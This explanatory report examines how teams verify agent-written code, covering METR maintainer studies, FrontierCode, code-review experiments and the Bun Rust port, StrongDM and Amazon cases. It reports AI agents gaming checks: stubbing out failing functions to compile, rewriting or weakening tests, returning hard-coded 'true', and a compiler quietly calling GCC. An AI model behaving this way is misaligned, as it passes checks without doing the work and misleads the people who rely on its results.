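In Sonar's 2026 survey, 38% of developers said that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's, according to TechRadar's *How far can AI coding agents go independently?*. Respondents also reported that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code. The same article cites a GitLab survey in which 84% of developers and technology buyers agreed that the biggest challenge with AI-generated code is governing what happens after it is created. In a third survey, by Gearset, trust in AI was 82% for building software and 58% for releasing it.

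The article gives no sample sizes or question wording, and its author is a vice-president at Gearset. All three companies sell tools for checking, managing or releasing code, so they benefit if customers worry about these steps. In Sonar's survey, 62% of developers did not say that AI code takes more effort to review.

He and colleagues found that AI-labeled pull requests took 20% longer to merge after the first human review. This fits the complaint of the 38%, but it measures elapsed time, and a pull request can wait two days for ten minutes of a reviewer's attention. Neither the survey nor the company's records measured how long reviewers spent reading the code or whether they opened the tests.

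## Expert review of code that passed its tests

A company's records show who approved a change, but not whether the approval was right. Researchers can study that by asking experts whether they would merge code that has passed its tests. In a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. Two came from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged.

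The AI patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR put each patch on a private copy of the project on GitHub and did not reveal its author. The maintainers accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. They had no automated checks to consult because METR could not keep these running on old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

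METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers checked 31 of these patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and audits of the same benchmark suggest that its tests reject valid patches more often than that. If the assumption is wrong, METR's results overstate how lenient the tests are.

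### Adjusting for maintainers who reject merged code

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, although the projects had merged all of them. On average, they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points on which maintainers differ.

An agent's patches would presumably meet the same pickiness. METR therefore divides the share of AI patches that the maintainers accepted by the share of human patches that they accepted:

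adjusted acceptance = AI patches accepted / human patches accepted

A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 34 / 68, or 50%. A model whose patches they accept 68% of the time, as often as the merged human patches, would score 100%.

After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that for every 100 tasks, the agents passed the tests on about 58 and the maintainers accepted about 23, or 33 after the adjustment. By this calculation, maintainers would still not accept about four in ten of the patches that passed, though METR's own summary puts the share at roughly half. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

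The adjustment rests on only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty from such a small sample. The maintainers' true acceptance rate for merged, human-written patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 15 and 29 points. Dividing by this rate also corrects only for good patches that maintainers reject. If they also accept some faulty ones, the real gap is larger.

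The comparison also favors people, because the human patches were final versions that their writers could revise after review, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore does not claim that agents cannot write mergeable code. Better instructions or a round of review comments might fix many of the problems.

### Faults that the tests should have caught

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some contained bugs or did not resolve the issue, some broke other code, and some were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions.

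In the first two cases, the tests missed faults they are meant to catch. The third reason is different because the tests aren't meant to measure code quality. Suppose an agent writes a refund function that holds the right refunds but repeats the $500 limit in four files. Every test of its behavior can rightly pass, but a maintainer may still reject the code because whoever lowers the limit to $300 will have to find all four copies. The 24-point gap includes rejections for poor quality as well as for faults the tests missed, so it is not an error rate for the tests.

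The types of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found broken core functionality in more of its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. So the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments can grow even while the tests work as well as before.

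It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn it reversed. METR calls this suggestive evidence at most.

METR also converted the scores into 50% time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so METR is more confident that there is a large difference than it is in the exact figures.

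### Fifteen patches, none ready to merge

In an earlier, smaller study in August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed the maintainers' hidden tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR's own researchers then reviewed 15 of the patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

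| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Only one of the four passing patches had a functional fault. The other kinds of problem were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones, so test results seemed to be little help in predicting them, though four patches are too few to be sure. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable. Even if an agent saves a developer most of the time a task would take, repairs may still take a third of that time.

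The two studies are hard to compare. The reviewers in the 2025 study were not the projects' maintainers, knew that an agent had written the code, and counted missing tests against it. The tasks were also much larger, with human-written solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The 2025 reviewers also did not assess any human patches, which would have shown how strict they were.

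### Grading newer models on whether a patch could be merged

The newest model METR tested dates from September 2025. The closest evidence for 2026 models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark built by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers made 150 tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer wrote down the requirements a patch had to meet to be merged.

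Some of these requirements are blockers, and a patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of requirements it meets. Tests check behavior, scripts check formatting and how much code the patch touches, and a language model judges quality against the maintainer's written criteria. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, but a fault-enforcing test can pass this same before-and-after check.

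One task asks for a function that prints all of a C++ program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. The maintainer made this a blocker because if someone later changed where the function sends its output, only the first line would move.

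When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with 43% more blockers. The table shows how far four models' scores fell from the previous version.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
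| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

The new version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. These requirements appear in neither the request nor the visible tests, so an agent has to infer them from the code.

A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of patches that could be merged is at least as high as the score and may be higher. The leading model's score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would reject more than half of its patches. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition publishes this pass rate separately. Lu and colleagues also compare the models only with one another, not with human contributors, which leaves the problem that METR's adjustment was meant to solve. In 80% of the tasks in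 version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because audits had found overlooked edge cases in the merged code. People's original patches might therefore score well below 100% too.

No maintainer reads the individual patches, so the result depends on how closely the written criteria and the language model match a maintainer's judgment. To test the criteria, each task's author tries to write an incomplete solution that passes and a valid one that fails. Cognition evaluated its own product and says that its grading produces 81% fewer errors than other leading benchmarks.

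### How people review code labeled as AI-written

In METR's human baseline, expert reviewers disagreed with past merge decisions about a third of the time, but this can't show how many faults reviewers miss. To measure that, researchers would have to plant faults in code and count how many the reviewers report, as mutation testing does with test suites. Recent experiments on AI-labeled code planted faults but mostly measured something other than how many were reported.

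Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained two to four planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied the author's rank, shown on a label, and the disclosure in the commit message of whether the author had used AI. The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author, but they rated identical code lower for quality, readability and security when it appeared to come from a junior engineer.

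Reviewers' ratings depended partly on a label that carried no information about the code. Some reviewers also left no comment on code with planted bugs, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment. They did not report how many bugs the reviewers found. The result may not hold for pull requests that an agent opens under its own name, because nearly all the reviewers used AI to write code themselves and the disclosure described a person who had used a tool.

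In an experiment in Sweden, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the gaze of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some parts were labeled as generated by a language model. Reviewers looked at labeled code for longer, up to 60% longer for the more complex parts. Their eyes moved across labeled and unlabeled code in jumps of the same size, which the researchers take to mean that they read the labeled code no more thoroughly, although many participants believed they had read it more thoroughly.

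Trust in AI changed what some reviewers looked for. Those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic, while those who trusted it more expected few logical errors and concentrated on readability and style. A reviewer with more trust might check the variable names in the refund function and overlook the $5,000 limit. Some participants also compared the code with the prompt shown in the label to see whether the model had done what it was asked, which would expose a misread limit.

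One engineer glanced over labeled code for anything absurd and would otherwise "depend on the test cases". Khojah and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. This is reasonable if the tests are sound, but if an agent wrote them from its own misreading, a reviewer who relies on them adds nothing to the automated check. Khojah and colleagues provided no tests and did not score whether participants found the planted faults, so their study doesn't show whether the extra seconds helped.

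*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment by Singh and colleagues that comes closest to measuring an error rate. In the experiment, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. The results did not support an effect from labeling the author as a person or an AI, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. This fits the worry about growing pull requests, although complexity is not the same as size.

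In Rahman and colleagues' own survey, 239 practitioners described being more careful with AI-written code. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19.4% for a person's. Reasoning through the critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence for 55.2% to approve AI-written changes, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones, and respondents said they relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes. These are good habits, but reviewers may not follow them in practice. The eye-tracking experiment found a gap between what reviewers reported and what they did, and in the company that doubled its output, written review comments became rarer for all code.

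### What AI reviewers catch

A team short of reviewers can have a second model review each patch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how well this works on 90 agent-written patches for the web framework Django, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers classed 55 patches as wrong, mostly because they failed the stronger SWE-ABS tests, and 35 as correct.

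Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could read the project and run their own tests, but could not see the original fix or go online. The table shows the share of wrong patches that each model accepted.

| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
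| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were much rarer, with reviewers rejecting correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews (9%) across all models and settings. When they rejected a wrong patch, they usually named the fault that the failing test had exposed, so most of these rejections were not lucky guesses.

Suppose 17 of every 100 passing patches are wrong, which is about the share that SWE-ABS finds for Django. A reviewer that accepts 45% of those lets 8 through. With the average false alarm rate, it also rejects 7 of the 83 correct patches. About 9% of the 84 accepted patches are then wrong, down from 17%. An Opus review cost about nine cents, so it may well be worth having, but it would not replace a release gate.

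For 32 of the 55 patches labeled wrong, the original issue may not require what the failing test checks, so a reviewer who accepted one may have been right. Without those 32, the data no longer establish that higher effort catches more faults. Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose software puts every change through an AI review, but the findings are hardly favorable to that kind of review.

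AI reviewers may find faults more reliably when the code alone reveals them. In the small experiments of *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step early. For faults that only someone who knew the business would recognize, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, and it still did when the reviewers came from three different model families. For example, a function with the wrong refund limit, such as $5,000, can look correct, so any reviewer would need to see the original request to catch the error.

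*The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues for replacing human inspection with agents, concedes that a model reviewing code may miss the same faults it tends to introduce when writing code. It proposes using panels of different models that must agree. It also acknowledges that an unsure person will usually say so, whereas a model may approve the code without comment.

It is harder to establish whether people and AI catch different faults. Shen and colleagues used no human reviewers. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) tested models on security defects that human reviewers had already identified. This test can show that a model misses defects people find, but the data don't include defects that only the model would find.

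To learn whether people and models miss the same faults, researchers would have to give both the same patches with known faults. Suppose each misses half of the faults. If they miss faults independently, together they miss about a quarter. If they miss the same ones, the second review catches nothing new, and the team releases half of the faulty patches with both reviewers' approval.

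## Reports from teams that release agent-written code

Some teams have released or published large programs that agents wrote, and have described how they decided the code was good enough. These accounts are weaker evidence than experiments, because nobody repeated the projects without the agents or without the checks. But they cover how teams decide whether to release a huge amount of new code that passes its tests, which experiments leave out.

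### A C compiler built on other people's tests

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, who worked on ImpossibleBench, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. He reported that the 100,000-line program can build the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

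Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He argues that an agent solves whatever problem the tests define, so the tests have to be nearly perfect. He mostly collected existing compiler test suites and wrote scripts that build well-known open-source programs, and he added tests when he noticed a new kind of mistake. Late in the project, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up continuous integration with stricter rules to prevent this.

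The Linux kernel was harder to divide among the agents than a test suite. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work. Carlini therefore used GCC, an established C compiler, as the oracle. A script compiled a few of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC, then checked whether the kernel worked. If it did, the new compiler had compiled those files well enough. If not, the script gave some of them back to GCC and tried again to narrow down the fault. This let each agent work on different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler had compiled two particular files, so Carlini also had to search for such pairs.

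Carlini had asked for a compiler with no dependencies, but this one still needs GCC. Starting Linux on an x86 processor requires some 16-bit code that fits into 32 kB. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kB, so it calls GCC for that step, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would pass. Running the same test on a machine without GCC would expose the substitution, but only someone who remembered the original request would think to do that.

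Tests of correct output also don't measure speed, and the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. SpecBench found that a C compiler written by the same model also accepted many invalid programs.

Carlini published the compiler as an experiment and warned that it could not yet replace a real one, so no customer depended on his judgment. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, later reviewed the source code and was generally impressed, according to the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026).

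### Half a million lines of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Its developers originally wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Many of Bun's bugs came from memory that was released too early, twice or never. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects much of the code that causes such bugs.

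In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

About 64 agents worked at a time. One agent translated each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for faults. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code compiled and looked plausible, but the reviewers noticed that it released memory that another library was still using.

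Early on, when told to get every part of the program to compile, the agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

People could trust Bun's own tests because they had tested the Zig version for years. They are written in TypeScript and run on top of Bun, so the same files can test either version. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests and makes about 1.4 million assertions. Sumner merged the port on May 14, after the suite had passed on all six platforms and he had made sure the tests were actually running.

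Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, but that doesn't rule out edits. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch news report, mentions critics who pointed out that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass.

Some edits to the tests may have been legitimate. One test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack memory at that depth. The Rust version uses less memory per level, so it read the file and failed the test. For the test to pass, somebody had to change it or add an artificial limit to the program. Distinguishing such a correction from a weakened test requires reading the edit and working out what the test was for.

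Sumner did not read all the new code before merging it. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences between the two versions, read much of the Rust code alongside the Zig original, and tried a number of commands. He writes that he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not yet to release it.

### Defects found after the merge

By July 8, the team knew of 19 features that had worked in Zig and broken in Rust, and had fixed them all. Most of the faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Imagine that the refund program contained this line of Rust:

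```rust
debug_assert!(record_refund(800));
```

The similar-looking line in Zig would always record the refund and then check that this had worked. In Rust, the compiler removes the whole line from the version users get, so nothing records the refund. The line still runs in a debug build, the version developers use while working. In Bun, the missing call was in the development server, and some React projects broke when a developer changed a file. A test of a debug build would have passed.

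In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Those projects also ran into a counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig version. The Zig version rarely reached that error, so comparing the two versions on small projects would have revealed neither problem.

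Two other faults were a crash on certain text files with an odd number of bytes, and a stray letter that turned the package name "oxfmt" into "oxfmtr" on screen.

Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that no longer occur in the new one. By those counts the port did much more good than harm, but they don't show how serious each bug was, and the 19 include only faults that somebody had noticed.

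The team also ran 11 rounds of automated security review and began fuzzing Bun's parsers, which means feeding them a constant stream of generated input to see what breaks. Fuzzing can find crashes without anyone specifying the correct output. After 100 billion runs, it had led to about 15 pull requests, which people review.

Some users received the Rust version of Bun before its stable release. Claude Code switched to it in June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of Rust source files inside the installed program. Sumner says barely anyone noticed the change. Prisma, which runs customers' applications on Bun, found in tests that the Rust version handled two problems Prisma had met with the old one: a memory leak and database connections that never recovered after a pause. This is useful outside evidence, but Prisma was not checking for faults that the Rust version might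 have introduced.

The stable release came on August 20, 98 days after the merge. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bun by then passed 1,517 more tests than version 1.3 had from the suite of Node.js, the program it aims to replace. The team had added many features in those months, so checking the port did not take all of that time. Still, a company that planned a similar project around the 11-day figure would fall far behind schedule.

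Defects reported since the release are hard to trace to the port. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 list two regressions, a hang and two kinds of crash, among other fixes. One of the regressions first appeared in version 1.4.1, so the port didn't cause it. *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (エンジニアノート, 2026), a Japanese engineer's migration log, describes four places where existing projects broke after the upgrade. In one, reading from a paused data stream returned only the first piece instead of all the waiting data. The engineer attributes all four to the way the old code was written. They could equally reflect deliberate changes in 1.4, which changed far more than Bun's programming language.

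The team later ported a second program, the TypeScript type checker, and the port passes all 51,210 of the original's conformance tests. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, writes that such tests "aren't enough" for a program this complex. So the team deliberately misconfigured 72 popular open-source projects and compared the two type checkers' errors, which had to match in file, line, column and error code. These broken projects provide inputs that the test writers may never have considered.

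### What both projects had from the start

The compiler and the port are favorable cases because the right answers existed before the agents began. Carlini had GCC and test suites that compiler developers had written for their own use, and Sumner had the Zig program and its tests. If an agent misunderstood what Bun should do with a file, an old test was likely to fail, because it was written before the agent's code and could not contain the same misreading. With the $5,000 refund limit, the agent's misreading ended up in both the code and the tests.

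Sumner and Carlini were also unusually well placed to supervise the work. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun himself, and Carlini had used the same compiler project to test earlier Claude models.

A shop that asks for a new refund rule has none of this. So the two projects are good evidence that agents can translate or reimplement software that people already understand, but they provide little evidence about new features, which have to start from a written request.

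### StrongDM's scenarios outside the codebase

StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can access company systems, has agents build new software without those advantages. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, describes the approach of its three-person AI team. Two of the team's rules are that people must not write code and must not review it. According to StrongDM's summary, people define what the system should do, the situations it must handle and its constraints, and the agents do the rest.

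McCarthy's team began with ordinary tests and found that its agents gamed them. A function that simply returned "true" could pass a narrow test, and an agent could rewrite a test in the codebase to match its code. The team therefore switched to what it calls scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish. It often stores these outside the codebase, much like held-out tests.

A language model judges the results, and the team measures what it calls satisfaction:

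satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

Many of the scenarios involve other companies' services, such as Slack, Jira and Google Docs. The team built imitations of six services that behave like the originals, including in unusual cases. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations without hitting usage limits or disrupting a live service.

This arrangement deals with some of the weaknesses found in experiments. The agents can't edit the scenarios because they have no access to them, and a hard-coded answer is less likely to pass a realistic task than a narrow test. But the agents also revise the code in response to the results, so the scenarios lose some of their value as held-out tests.

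A satisfaction score can also hide a serious fault. Suppose the shop runs each of its 200 scenarios five times. Four scenarios involve large refunds without approval, and the software wrongly pays the refunds every time. It fails 20 of 1,000 runs, so satisfaction is 98%. Someone who checked only the score might release the software, even though the pattern would be obvious from the failures.

The judge and the imitations can be wrong too. If the team misunderstands how one of the six services handles an expired password, the team's imitation of that service will contain the same error, and software tested against the imitation will pass.

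McCarthy gives no figures for defects, incidents or customer complaints. Willison, an outside observer, saw a demonstration and wrote about it in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), but a demonstration can't show how often the software fails. The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer has room for improvement.

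### Amazon's approval rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported on an internal briefing note about failures in Amazon's online retail business. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that they affected a large part of the system, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one of the factors. One outage had taken the main shopping site down for six hours, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off*.

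The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) also describes the rule in its headline. Amazon already had ordinary code review, so the rule added a separate requirement for AI-assisted work. These reports all draw on internal documents that the Financial Times saw, so they do not independently confirm one another.

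Amazon had responded to similar reports about earlier disruptions at AWS, its cloud business. According to *A high blast radius*, a post on the blog of the software vendor Tessl, Amazon called those disruptions "user error, not AI error" and said the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. Amazon said this before the reports about its retail outages, so it was not responding to them.

Whether a person or a tool made a mistake matters little for a release gate. If an engineer accepts a bad change that an agent proposed, both made the mistake, and the change still got past the tests and the usual review. An outage doesn't show which check should have caught the change, or that AI made outages more likely. Showing that AI did so would require comparing changes made with and without it.

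Job cuts are another possible explanation for the outages. Tessl notes that Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in late 2025 and early 2026, many of them in engineering, and that some observers saw a link. If they are right, the rule gives more work to engineers who were already short-staffed because of the cuts.

### Which projects people write about

Companies choose which of their projects to describe. If twenty teams had agents port a large program and two succeeded, those two would probably write about it and the other eighteen would quietly return to the old version, so readers would see only the successes. News reports tend to overrepresent failures instead, because journalists are more likely to cover a six-hour outage than a month of uneventful releases.

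Many of the authors also have something to sell. Carlini and Sumner work for the company that sells Claude. McCarthy's account of his team is also an advertisement for a technically ambitious company, and in it he encourages readers to build their own software factories.

The details that count against the authors' interests are therefore the most credible. Carlini had no commercial reason to reveal that his compiler calls GCC, and Sumner explained some of his 19 regressions and showed the code that caused them. Such details show how a fault can get past a large test suite, but not how often this happens, because nobody knows how many projects there were or how many faults remain undiscovered.

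### Whether people should read the code

Amazon's reported rule comes closest to requiring human review of every change, though it applies specifically to AI-assisted work by less senior engineers. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM treats human review as an obstacle even though the company makes security software. Carlini doesn't demand that people read every line, but he used to look for security holes in large companies' products, and he worries that programmers may release software they have never personally verified.

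The best argument for reading all the code is that tests cover only what somebody thought to test. A comment in Bun's code described the value 64 as a placeholder until a later phase of the work. No test used enough file names to reveal the problem, and the reviewing agents let it through. A person who read the comment might well have asked whether the later phase had happened.

The difficulty is the amount of code. The port added about a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful reading, one person would need 2,500 hours to review it, or more than a year of full-time work. The pace at Bun has since increased. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a user critical of the project, counts 15,800 commits by its bot in one month and more than 5,000 open pull requests. If people were required to review everything, they could end up approving many changes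 after reading little of the code. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests with a written human review fell by almost half.

McCarthy takes a second position, that people should review the specification and the tests but not the code. Mistakes such as the $5,000 limit begin when a person or an agent misunderstands a request, and they are easier to see in a sentence or a scenario than in a thousand lines of code. A few people can read all the scenarios, and agents can then run them far more often than anyone could test the software by hand. If reviewers can't keep up with the code, it is better for them to read the specification and scenarios carefully, because these are short and important.

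This works for behavior that somebody has described. But attackers look for behavior that no user story describes, so access control is a hard test of the method. Tests of a finished product can also miss problems inside the code, such as GPT-5.5's unused library or the poor style that METR's maintainers objected to. Readability may matter less if no person will ever read the code, as McCarthy could argue, but agents still have to extend it, and in SlopCodeBench their code got worse as they did.

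CodeRabbit, which sells review tools, argues that the amount of review should depend on how much harm a failure could do. It says that passing checks build confidence in the behavior they cover, but that a change that works as specified can still bring more risk than it is worth. The company proposes a review gate to pick out the consequential changes. Meta already applies the same idea by generating tests only for high-risk changes.

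A simple calculation makes the case for this position. Reviewing a change is worth the cost if

chance of a fault × chance that the reviewer notices it × harm if released > cost of the review

Suppose 10% of the changes that pass the tests are faulty, a reviewer notices half of the faults, and a review costs $50. Reviewing a change is then worthwhile if a fault would cost more than $1,000. A change to the refund limit easily meets that condition, because a few wrong payments would cost more, but a change to the color of a button does not, and skipping its review leaves more time to review the refund change.

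The weakness of sorting changes by risk is that someone has to estimate the harm before the failure. Amazon's rule avoids this by using the engineer's seniority, which is easy to check but a poor guide to what a change could break. Sorting by subject works for obvious cases such as payments, passwords and deleted data. But Bun's placeholder was a single number in code that stores file names, and it crashed real projects even though hardly anyone would have marked it for a closer look. A team that sorts changes by risk therefore also needs to read a random sample of those it classed as safe, to find out how often it misclassifies them.
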